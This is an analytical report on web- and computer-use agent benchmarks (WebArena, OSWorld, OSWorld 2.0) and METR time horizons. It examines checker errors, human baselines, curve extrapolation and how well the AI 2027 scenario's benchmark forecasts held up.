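# What web-agent benchmark scores imply for forecasts of autonomous AI agents

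## WebArena, its scores from 2023 to 2026, and what human parity means on it

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on websites by reading pages, clicking, typing and submitting forms. A user gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as to find an old order or post a question on a forum, and the agent works out the steps. WebArena is a standard test of such agents, released by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in July 2023. Since then, the best published success rate, meaning the share of tasks an agent completes according to the benchmark's checker, has risen from 14% to about 76%. People completed 78% of a sample of the same tasks.

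How much a forecaster can infer from those figures depends first on what each one measures, even if they appear to show that agents are close to human parity.

### From an instruction to a verdict

WebArena's 812 tasks run on self-hosted copies of websites, so agents don't encounter CAPTCHAs or unexpected page changes. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built an online shop, a Reddit-like forum, a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab, a content manager for running an online store, and a map. They added an offline Wikipedia and user manuals for reference. The data comes from real sites, with about 90,000 products in the shop and more than 127,000 posts in the forum. Testers can reset the sites to the same starting state before each run.

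The researchers made the tasks by filling in 241 templates with different details, about three times each. "Fork metaseq" and "Fork all repos from Facebook" come from the same template, but the second takes much more work.

WebArena always tests a language model together with a scaffold, the software that shows the model the page, offers it actions and manages its attempts. The original scaffold turned each page into a compact text outline with a number beside every button, link and field. The model then chose one action at a time (click, type, scroll, switch tabs, go to an address, stop), for up to 30 steps.

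In one WebArena task, the agent must post a question asking "whether I need a car in NYC". This requires finding the New York section of the forum, opening the form for a new post, writing the question, submitting it and stopping. The checker looks only at the latest post, testing whether its address contains "/f/nyc" and its text contains "a car in NYC". The agent gets one point if both are true and zero otherwise.

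For tasks that ask for information, the checker grades the agent's answer. Some answers must match a reference exactly, others need only contain the reference text, and for the loosest formats GPT-4 judges whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing. A few tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop never lists, and the agent passes these by answering that the task cannot be done.

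### The scores, and what produced them

The table gives the leading published scores on all 812 tasks. *ColorBrowserAgent* (Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) report their own systems' scores. The other figures come from Steel.dev's *WebArena* leaderboard, which links its entries to papers and project pages and was current to 27 May 2026. *cotomi Act* lists the same numbers for SteP, Operator, CUGA and OpAgent.

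| Date | System | Success rate | Main novelty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | GPT-4 baseline | 14.41% | Starting point: a general model with simple prompts | Zhou and colleagues |
| By July 2024 | SteP | 33.5% | Scaffold: hand-written policies for the test's sites | Steel.dev |
| October 2024 | AgentOccam | 45.7% | Scaffold: simpler page text and actions, plus a judge | Steel.dev |
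| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | 58.1% | Model: trained to operate a browser | Steel.dev |
| 2025 | IBM CUGA | 61.7% | Scaffold | Steel.dev |
| January 2026 | ColorBrowserAgent | 71.2% | Scaffold: stored site knowledge and running summaries | *ColorBrowserAgent* |
| February 2026 | OpAgent | 71.6% | Scaffold: several cooperating agents | Steel.dev |
| By May 2026 | WebTactix | 74.3% | Scaffold around the model DeepSeek v3.2 | Steel.dev |
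| May 2026 | cotomi Act | 75.7% | Scaffold: compressed history, voting on each action | Oyamada and colleagues |

Only Operator owed its place mainly to a new model. The label "scaffold" describes what the developers built, but some of the gain can still come from the underlying model, because a scaffold written in 2026 usually uses a much better model than one written in 2024.

Comparisons that change only the model or only the scaffold are more informative. With WebArena's original prompts, according to Steel.dev, GPT-3.5 scored just under 9%, GPT-4 11.7% and GPT-4o 13.05%, so two model upgrades added about four points. GPT-4o scored 54.6% when run in a scaffold named WebOperator. A single sentence in the prompt can also matter. Zhou and colleagues first told GPT-4 to stop if it believed a task was impossible, and it gave up on more than half of the feasible tasks. When they deleted that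 instruction, its score rose from 11.70% to 14.41%, the score at which charts of WebArena progress now usually begin.

A strong model can also score poorly. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks with limits of 15 and 25 steps. It passed only 26% to 31% of them under the original checker, about the same as SteP's score on the full set two years earlier. These scores depend on the scaffold and step limit as well as the model, so they don't show that GPT-5.5 is only as capable as a web agent from 2024.

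Scaffolds can also contain knowledge of the test. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) pointed out that SteP, which then led the leaderboard, had hard-coded policies for WebArena's specific tasks, such as how to reach a user's profile on the forum. WebArena has no held-out tasks that would expose this. Oyamada and colleagues mark SteP, Operator, CUGA and OpAgent as using site-specific hints, while cotomi Act received only clarifications about answer format. In that respect, cotomi Act's score in the last row of the table was somewhat harder to achieve than the scores above it.

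Some results reported under the WebArena name do not belong in the table because changes to the checker or the pages made them results on a different test, though the experiments themselves may be reasonable. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes an evaluation in which five copies of GPT-4.1 vote on whether an answer is right. *CI4A* (2026) tested its agent on a rebuilt version of the sites in which new interface components replaced the old ones.

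### The people behind the 78.24%

Human parity means that an agent's success rate equals the human baseline on the same tasks, scored by the same checker. Both conditions are problematic on WebArena.

The human baseline comes from five computer science graduate students, who attempted 170 of the 812 tasks, one from each of 170 templates chosen by Zhou and colleagues. The students completed 133 of the tasks (78.24%), taking 110 seconds per task on average. They did worse at looking things up (74.68%) than at navigating sites and changing things on them (81.32%), and they recognised every impossible task as impossible.

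About half of the students' failures were small mistakes, such as giving the travel distance when the task asked for the travel time, giving a name but not the requested email address, or leaving a product form partly filled in. In the other half, the students strayed further from the task. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that people with other backgrounds might score differently, since many of the tasks need specialist knowledge. An average web user may not know what a merge request on GitLab is, or how to create a product in a store's content manager.

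The human score of 78.24% also comes from a small sample of 170 tasks. Treating those tasks as independent draws gives a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 84%.

There are now two ways to set cotomi Act against the students. On all 812 tasks it scored 75.7%, a little below their 78.24%. On the subset that people had tried, it scored 80.4% against their 78.2%. (Oyamada and colleagues count 179 tasks in that subset, using the human runs that WebArena's developers released, where the original paper has 170.)

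Only the subset comparison uses the same tasks for agents and people, though other conditions may differ. The subset is easier than the full benchmark. SteP scores 40.8% on the subset and 33.5% on all 812 tasks, CUGA 64.3% and 61.7%, and OpAgent 74.9% and 71.6%. Comparing an agent's score on all 812 tasks with the human figure therefore puts the agent at a disadvantage. Nobody knows what the students would have scored on the full set, but the agents' results suggest it would have been below 78%.

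The results support calling cotomi Act level with five graduate students on the tasks they tried, but not better than humans. Its lead is about four tasks out of 179, well within the sampling error. It is also unclear whether the two scores were checked the same way. Oyamada and colleagues found that WebArena's automatic scorer wrongly passed or failed answers on a non-trivial fraction of tasks, so three annotators verified every verdict on their agent by hand. Zhou and colleagues report no such correction for the students. The clarifications of answer format that cotomi Act received may also have helped it avoid some of the mistakes that lost the students points.

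The date of that result is also uncertain, which affects any trend line drawn through the scores. The paper appeared in May 2026, but it cites an August 2025 press release from the developer, the Japanese company NEC, for the 80.4% score. In an interview with NEC, project manager Masahiro Tani said the team had planned to announce the system at the end of 2025 but moved the announcement up to August. The agent may therefore have reached the human baseline nine months before the paper came out.

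### How often the checkers are wrong

WebArena's checkers sometimes fail runs that did the task (false negatives) and sometimes pass runs that did not (false positives).

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed the recorded actions and screenshots from 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models labelled every run. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs, including every one on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' labels. The audit found that 15.3% of the fail verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs the agent had done the task but the checker rejected it, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken.

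WebArena did worse than the average. Five of its 23 audited failures, or 21.7%, were really successes. Its text matching had rejected the correct answer in all five. In one, the agent had correctly listed the five posts, out of the forum's top ten about books, that recommended a single book. With only 23 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 42%, so the audit is good evidence that the problem exists but not of how common it is. Gan and colleagues give a steadier estimate from a larger set. Their reviewers checked the failed GPT-5.5 runs on the 165 tasks and found 9 to 14 successes per setting, which raised the scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points.

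Neither audit looked for false positives. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, and Gan and colleagues corrected scores only upwards. The true scores could therefore be lower than these corrections suggest. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* gives an example of a false positive. A task requires the agent to retrieve some data, but the original checker passes an agent that opens the right page and reports nothing, because it tests only the page address.

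*WebArena Verified*, published in 2025, reports the most thorough repair so far, including an audit of all 812 tasks. It keeps the websites but rewrites ambiguous instructions, corrects faulty reference answers and replaces the brittle checkers. An agent now has to return a structured reply that states what kind of task it performed, whether it succeeded and what data it found. If a task asks for monthly counts of successful orders, the new checker treats "Jan" and "January" as the same value. For tasks that change something on a site, it checks the stored data behind the page. The repairs cut false negatives by about 11% on the one baseline agent tested.

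OpenAI and Meta have since run their models on this version. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 67.3% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and 65.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, from July 2026, describes a run over all 812 tasks with a general-purpose browser tool and up to 150 tool calls per task, whereas the original scaffold stopped after 30 steps.

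OpenAI's two figures are lower than cotomi Act's 75.7%, but the instructions, checkers and scaffolds all differ, so the gap does not show that agents got worse or that the old scores were inflated. The figures also can't be compared with the human score of 78.24%, because the students who set it took the unrepaired test. OpenAI reports a human score alongside its result on OSWorld, a test of desktop use, but not alongside its result on WebArena-Verified. Human parity on the repaired tasks has no definite meaning until someone tests people on them.

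A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score that a perfect agent could get, and it lies below 100% where tasks or checkers are faulty. On WebArena, a perfect agent could beat the human baseline of 78%, because half of the students' failures were slips on tasks that can be done, such as giving a distance instead of a time. Without those slips, the students would have scored about 89%. *WebATLAS* (2025) makes a common mistake when it cites the 78% as a sign that many WebArena tasks cannot be performed.

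The highest score an agent can reach on WebArena depends on faults in the benchmark that have little to do with human performance. *Web$hell* (2026) reports that 23 of the 812 tasks in WebArena-Verified could not be reproduced because the Wikipedia copy they need was no longer available for download. Counting those tasks as failures would cap every agent's score at 97.2%. On the original version, checkers that reject correct answers lower the cap further, but no audit has established by how much. A task whose checker rejects every correct answer stays failed however capable the agent is, so such tasks make up a growing share of the remaining failures as agents improve.

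The human score of 78.24% is how often five students, some of them presumably new to running an online store, got a task entirely right in about two minutes. It doesn't measure full competence. A store manager who used the same content manager every day and had a reason to reread the question before answering would score differently, but WebArena's human baseline has never included one.

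## Whether the score curve can be extrapolated to human parity and beyond

A forecaster can estimate when agents will match people on WebArena by extrapolating the best scores, which rose for almost three years. This assumes that progress is steady and that whatever drove it will continue. It also assumes, usually implicitly, that the benchmark allows scores to keep following the same curve up to the human score of 78% and beyond.

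### How steady the rise was

A chart of record scores looks steadier than the progress behind it because it omits new agents that score below the record, so the line never falls. Percentages also make the pace hard to judge. An agent that goes from 50% to 60% has eliminated a fifth of its failures, while one that goes from 90% to 100% has eliminated all of them. Because a success rate can't exceed 100%, its curve has to flatten near that limit, which a rising straight line would eventually pass.

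A success rate p cannot exceed 100%, so statisticians convert it into a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. GPT-4 scored 14.41% in July 2023, or about one success for every six failures, which gives a logit of −1.78. At 50% the odds are even and the logit is 0. Logits have no upper limit, so they can keep rising at a constant rate. When they do, the success rate follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which is steepest at 50% and flattens towards 100%.

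On this scale, progress on WebArena was uneven. The best score gained 0.09 logits a month from July 2023 to July 2024, 0.17 a month from then until OpenAI's Operator in January 2025, and 0.05 a month from Operator to cotomi Act in May 2026. SteP may have reached its 33.5% before July 2024, which would change the first two rates but not the last. These rates and the back-test below are this report's own calculations from the published scores.

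### A back-test from January 2025

Suppose a forecaster in January 2025 had used only two scores, GPT-4's 14.41% and Operator's 58.1%, which came 18 months later.

A straight line from the score of 14.41% in July 2023 to Operator's 58.10% in January 2025 rises 2.43 points a month. If extended, the line would cover the remaining 20.14 points to the human baseline of 78.24% in 8.3 months, reaching it in September 2025.

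To fit a logistic curve, the forecaster converts both scores to logits, −1.782 and 0.327. The logit rose by an average of 0.117 a month over the 18 months, so the odds of success grew by about 12% a month. The human baseline has a logit of 1.280. At that rate, closing the remaining gap of 0.953 takes 8.1 months, which again gives September 2025.

The agreement between the linear and logistic extrapolations is weak support for the projected date, because a logistic curve is nearly straight through the middle of its range. The two differ little until scores get high. By May 2026 the straight line reaches 97% and the logistic curve 90%, both above the best published score on all 812 tasks, which was 75.7%.

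That logistic curve assumes that a perfect agent would score 100%. If faulty tasks put the ceiling at some lower level c, the forecaster has to use ln(p / (c − p)) instead. With an assumed ceiling of 85%, the monthly gain becomes 0.131 and parity moves to about February 2026. With a ceiling of 80%, parity moves to autumn 2026.

| Curve through the two scores | October 2024 | May 2026 | Reaches 78.24% |
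|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 50.8% | 96.9% | September 2025 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 49.4% | 90.0% | September 2025 |
| Logistic, ceiling 85% | 50.4% | 80.4% | Early 2026 |
| Logistic, ceiling 80% | 50.9% | 76.8% | Autumn 2026 |
| Best published score | 45.7% | 75.7% | Not by May 2026 |

A forecaster can't determine the right ceiling from scores in the middle of the curve. In October 2024 the three logistic curves are 1.5 points apart, less than the sampling error alone, which is about 3 points either way on a test of 812 tasks. By May 2026 they are 13 points apart. The forecaster can identify the ceiling only once the scores flatten, and by then the predicted date may already have passed.

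The 80% ceiling comes closest to the May 2026 score, but this is poor evidence for that ceiling, because anyone who chooses the ceiling after seeing the scores can match one more of them almost exactly. An audit of which tasks are impossible to pass would be much better evidence than the shape of the curve.

How accurate the forecast looks also depends on when cotomi Act reached its score. NEC announced its result on the human-tested subset in August 2025, so parity on those tasks came a month before the predicted date. If the same run produced the 75.7% on all 812 tasks, that score nearly matches the 75.9% that the first logistic curve gives for that month. Progress would then have followed the curve until August 2025 and, as far as published records show, stopped for the next nine months.

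### Why the records fell behind the curve

Faulty tasks are the best-documented explanation. When Gan and colleagues corrected the checker's wrong verdicts, GPT-5.5's scores rose by about 5 to 8 points, and a similar correction would bring the leaderboard entries in the low seventies close to the human figure. Checker mistakes can't explain the 24% of tasks that cotomi Act failed, because three annotators had already checked the verdicts on its attempts by hand, but some of those tasks might be impossible for any agent to complete.

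The remaining tasks may also be unusually hard. On WebArena-Verified, the repaired version, GPT-5.4 scored only two points higher than GPT-5.2. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop use, GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, up from 47.3% for GPT-5.2. The OSWorld figures come from a chatbot's summary of OpenAI's figures, which a reader posted on the blog of the AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group. The web tasks may need abilities that improved less, or OpenAI's scaffold may have limited both models' scores.

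Every WebArena record after Operator came from a new scaffold, while the leading laboratories turned to other tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a new flagship, lists computer-use results on three benchmarks, none of them WebArena. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, cites a successor to OSWorld.

This shift probably explains much of the gap, since models kept improving quickly on the tests that laboratories still reported. The small gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. Running a leading 2026 model on all 812 original tasks in a strong scaffold, and checking its failures by hand, would largely settle the question.

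The assumption that whatever drove the scores up would continue was only partly right. Models kept improving, but the laboratories with the best models stopped publishing scores on the original WebArena.

### OSWorld went past its human baseline

OSWorld is an example of how scores can rise when laboratories stay interested in a benchmark. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong released it in April 2024. An agent gets a computer running Ubuntu Linux and a task such as adding page numbers to a document or filling the background of an image with green. According to a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best scores rose from under 10% to almost 70%, against a human baseline of 72%. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% by June 2026.

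The scores didn't level off at the human baseline, and there was no particular reason to expect them to. The baseline came from college students, some of whom were probably using programs such as the image editor GIMP for the first time. As on WebArena, the human score is a poor estimate of the highest achievable score.

OSWorld is now close to saturation, the point at which the best scores are too near the ceiling to distinguish better agents from worse ones. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. If agents fail all of those tasks, the ceiling is about 90%, but it may be higher because some of the errors are lax checks that make a task easier to pass. By June 2026, frontier agents' scores were clustered between 79% and 83%.

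Another problem with OSWorld's curve is that the test changed while scores were rising. In July 2025 its developers released OSWorld-Verified, which altered most of the instructions and checkers, and they later changed another 10% of the instructions. Fixing a broken task can raise the score of an agent that hasn't improved. About 10% of the tasks also depend on live websites, so their difficulty can change without anyone editing them.

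It is also unclear which skill a higher OSWorld score reflects. Epoch AI estimates that an agent can do 15% of the tasks using only terminal commands, and can replace much of the clicking in another 30% with commands and Python scripts. An agent that gets better at programming will therefore score higher even if it is no better at using a mouse.

### OSWorld 2.0 and its two scoring rules

In response, *OSWorld 2.0* introduced a much harder test in June 2026. Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original OSWorld tasks. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's guide, matches receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, and finds the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email changes the claim, and the agent has to ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

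Workflows average about 27 checkpoints, which are used to calculate two scores. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page defines full completion as the percentage of tasks that pass every checkpoint, and the partial score as the average share of checkpoints passed per task. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 20.6% full completion and a partial score of 54.8%. Since a completed task counts as 100% in both scores, the agent must have averaged about 43% on the tasks it didn't finish. For an expense claim, that could mean finding the right receipts but submitting the wrong amount.

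OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a subset of OSWorld 2.0 that works without internet access. The closest launch figure is 54.8%, though it comes from an earlier release and the full set of tasks. Comparing 72.6% with the 20.6% from launch would wrongly suggest that agents had more than tripled their completion rate in about three months.

OpenAI also gives partial scores on the offline subset for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol (65.7%), and for Claude Opus 5 (70.2%). Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* leaderboard adds later results for Simular's agent Sai and for Claude Fable 5.1.

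| System | Full completion | Partial score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | June release, all tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release, all tasks |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not given | 70.2% | August release, offline tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | August release, offline tasks |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Release not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release, with modified tasks and grading |

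Agents clearly improved after June, but the table isn't enough to estimate a growth rate. The highest completion rate, 41.7%, comes from a run in which Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading. Sai's 28.25% is a smaller gain over the launch record, but Sai cost $15.70 per task, compared with about $72 for the record run by Opus 4.8.

*WebArena-Pro*, a harder successor to WebArena, tests agents on 20 self-hosted web applications, and some tasks require understanding audio or video. The best agent tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 37.0% of the 300 tasks within 50 steps.

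OSWorld 2.0 uses long workflows because agents had become good at short ones, so its opening scores were bound to be lower and are not a setback for agents. In the same month, the same model scored 83.5% on the old test and 20.6% on the new one, which shows that success on two-minute tasks had not carried over to most of the longer workflows. A low opening score is weak evidence of how long the new test will last. Forecasters also can't join the two series into a single curve, because the drop between them depends on the choice of tasks.

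### How AI 2027's forecast turned out

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a useful check on this kind of forecasting. Its authors wrote that their picture of 2025 and 2026 relied heavily on extrapolating straight lines, including lines through benchmark scores. They predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025, up from Operator's 38%, and that a leading company's model would score 80% in early 2026. (One footnote puts a skilled non-expert human at 70% and another at 80%.)

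The first prediction came true slightly late. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) found agents behind schedule in the middle of the year. *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded that agents met the prediction in September 2025, weeks after the August date it used as the target.

That second verdict relies on scores from OSWorld-Verified, but the forecast was about the original OSWorld. *Checking in on AI-2027* treats the two as interchangeable, which favors the forecast. The July update altered so many tasks that agents might have needed longer to reach 65% on the test as it stood in April.

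Scores also reached 80% later than predicted, probably by a few months. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% in March 2026, and Opus 4.8 had 83.5% by June. The prediction was 10 to 12 months from publication, and it took at most 15. Progress was therefore roughly 70% to 80% of the predicted pace, or somewhat more if another model passed 80% before June.

The AI Futures Project's own grades are similar, but they cover much more than OSWorld, including company revenue and computing power. In February 2026, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, with the individual OSWorld result in a linked spreadsheet. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90%, after the project had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the calculation.

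AI 2027 was less accurate about SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The best score was 72% when the forecast came out, and AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project reports that the actual score was 74.5%. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey also overestimated progress on that test, predicting 88% for the end of 2025 when the result was 81%. Two benchmarks are a small sample, but the extrapolation that started from 38% was far more accurate than the one that started from 72%, where the score had much less room to rise before the curve had to flatten.

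## Comparison with METR's task time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by time horizon, which, unlike a benchmark score, has no maximum. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), partly because benchmarks were saturating so quickly that no common scale covered models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7. The paper found that the horizon on software and research tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If web agents follow a similar trend, a forecaster could extrapolate it past the point where WebArena stops being useful.

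### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and records how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. For tasks with no reliable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed a suite of 228 tasks, 29% of which had estimated times.

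An agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and METR estimates h and β for each agent. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the agent's time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a β of 0.6, each doubling of length cuts the odds of success by a factor of 1.8. An agent with a one-hour horizon would then complete 80% of tasks that take about 12 minutes, 65% of half-hour tasks, and 35% of two-hour tasks.

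A success rate cannot exceed 100% because it is the share of a fixed set of tasks that an agent completes. The time horizon h has no upper limit, because an agent that completes the whole set may still fail at longer tasks. But METR can measure h only with tasks that the best agents fail, and by May 2026 it was warning that its suite gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

A horizon measures task length by how long people take, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon means an agent succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. Among tasks of roughly the length of GPT-5's horizon, 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

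### METR's study of other domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, including WebArena and OSWorld. It took the WebArena task times from public recordings of people doing the tasks, presumably the five students who set the human baseline. It took the agents' results from the leaderboard, which gave only an overall score for each agent.

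A single percentage can't determine both h and β. METR therefore assumed β was about 0.6, its average on the software and research tasks, and searched for the h that would reproduce each agent's score given the task lengths.

As of March 2025, the best horizons in software, mathematics and science questions ranged from 50 minutes to 200 or more. Computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or about two minutes. They were growing at a similar rate but were roughly two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

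METR suggested that poor tools might explain some of the gap. OSWorld's developers had traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Poor tools are a less convincing explanation for WebArena, where agents can read the page as text and select a numbered button.

METR called each benchmark's result fairly noisy and warned of large errors where it had to assume β, especially when a horizon was far from the benchmark's typical task length. Leaderboards also mix different scaffolds. The study included too few short-horizon domains for METR to tell whether such domains would catch up or stagnate. METR expected all the benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same fields, because developers can readily train models on tasks that are easy to run and score.

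Records of which tasks each agent passed would show whether longer web tasks are harder for agents. METR's list of further experiments begins with collecting these records for WebArena and three other benchmarks.

### What the conversion does to a WebArena score

A simplified version of METR's conversion shows how much the horizon depends on β. If every WebArena task takes a person 110 seconds, the students' average, and β is 0.6, GPT-4's score of 14.41% in July 2023 converts to a horizon of 14 seconds. Operator's 58.1% converts to 2.7 minutes, close to METR's figure for early 2025, and cotomi Act's 75.7% to just under 7 minutes.

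With task length and β fixed, this horizon is the logit score converted to minutes, and each gain of 0.6 logits doubles it. The horizon doubled about every five months from GPT-4 to Operator, then only about once a year until May 2026. Published WebArena scores therefore fell behind the trend that METR had found up to March 2025, although the leading laboratories had largely stopped reporting them.

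The doubling time is also proportional to β. If the true β on WebArena were 1.0, the doubling time from GPT-4 to Operator would be eight and a half months instead of five, and if it were 0.4, about three and a half. METR's finding that computer use was improving about as fast as software thus relies partly on a β taken from software. METR saw the same problem on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, where the real β was much higher than 0.6 and the approximation made growth look too fast.

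Faulty tasks also limit the converted horizon. If 15% of WebArena's tasks were impossible to pass, a perfect agent would score 85% and appear to have a horizon of 14 minutes. If only 2.8% were impossible, the same agent's horizon would appear to be nearly two hours.

### An illustrative check against OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0, whose workflows take people a median of 1.6 hours, allows a rough check on the trend for computer use. A time horizon of two minutes in March 2025 would grow to about 27 minutes by June 2026 if it doubled every four months, or to about 9 minutes if it doubled every seven months.

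Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the workflows that June. If we assume that every workflow is 96 minutes long and that β is 0.6, the model's horizon is 96 × 2^(ln(0.206/0.794)/0.6), or about 20 minutes. The table gives the horizon for other scores and values of β.

| Score put into the formula | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, full completion, 20.6% | 9 min | 20 min | 38 min |
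| Fable 5.1, full completion, 41.7% | 54 min | 65 min | 76 min |
| Opus 4.8, partial score, 54.8% | 134 min | 120 min | 110 min |
| GPT-6 Astra, partial score, 72.6% | 519 min | 296 min | 189 min |

The result of twenty minutes lies between the two predictions, so it is compatible with growth at about the rate METR described. It can't show which doubling time is right, because changing β alone moves the result from the slow prediction to well past the fast one. The two-minute starting point is also uncertain. Fable 5.1's result, from a modified version of the test, suggests further growth after June.

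The horizons calculated from partial scores in the table are meaningless, because p in the formula is the chance of finishing a task, and a partial score also gives credit for unfinished tasks. Opus 4.8's partial score gives it a two-hour horizon, which implies that it would complete more than half of all 96-minute workflows, but it completed only a fifth of them. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of almost five hours is meaningless for the same reason.

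The gap between time horizons on computer use and on software tasks seems to have changed little. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon on software and research tasks at about 12 hours. That is 36 times the 20 minutes implied for Opus 4.8, a later model, on OSWorld 2.0.

A horizon between 2 and 30 minutes may also be a poor guide to ability. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that difficulty barely rose with length between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model predicted results on held-out tasks better than a close variant of METR's model did.

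The 20-minute estimate and the two predictions, 9 and 27 minutes, fall in that flat stretch. The stretch appears in software tasks and may not exist for web tasks. If it does, the tenfold rise in computer-use horizons since March 2025 reflects a fairly modest gain in ability, and the next tenfold rise would require a larger gain.

### The November 2026 update

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, released on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's new evaluations of public models on skills relevant to AI research. Faisal (2026), citing reporting by The Information, wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

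To measure horizons that long, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Such estimates are rough, and METR reported in its March note that 80% of its earlier estimates were within a factor of four of the task's true length. Random errors partly cancel across many tasks, but if METR generally overestimates the length of long tasks, the newest horizons would be too long.

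Models did worse on work that required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Applying the 3.6-month doubling time to web agents would be risky. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. It cautioned that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much. WebArena's tasks have automatic checkers, so training could speed up progress on them too. But other work done on websites, such as deciding whether a customer's complaint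 deserves a refund, can't be checked by looking for a phrase on the page.

### Objections to the trend, and replies

Critics have argued that METR's trend depends on too few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the best models' horizons grew from one hour to four during 2025, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, the long-run doubling time remained 196 days, but individual models' horizons are still sensitive to the choice of tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7.

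METR (2026) acknowledges limits of the time-horizon measure in a January note, citing its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. METR places more weight on the slope of the trend than on any one model's horizon, because a twofold error matters little when horizons have grown from seconds to hours.

A reanalysis from November 2026 supports that reply. METR treats each task's human time as exact and ignores failed human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in those times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

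By contrast, METR's March note suggests that noise in the task times may have inflated the longest horizons, and that correcting for it would shorten them by perhaps 30%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because the recorded lengths of those tasks would then be too short compared with those of easier tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

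The slope of METR's trend is therefore fairly certain, but the slope for web agents is much less certain because it depends on the assumed β.

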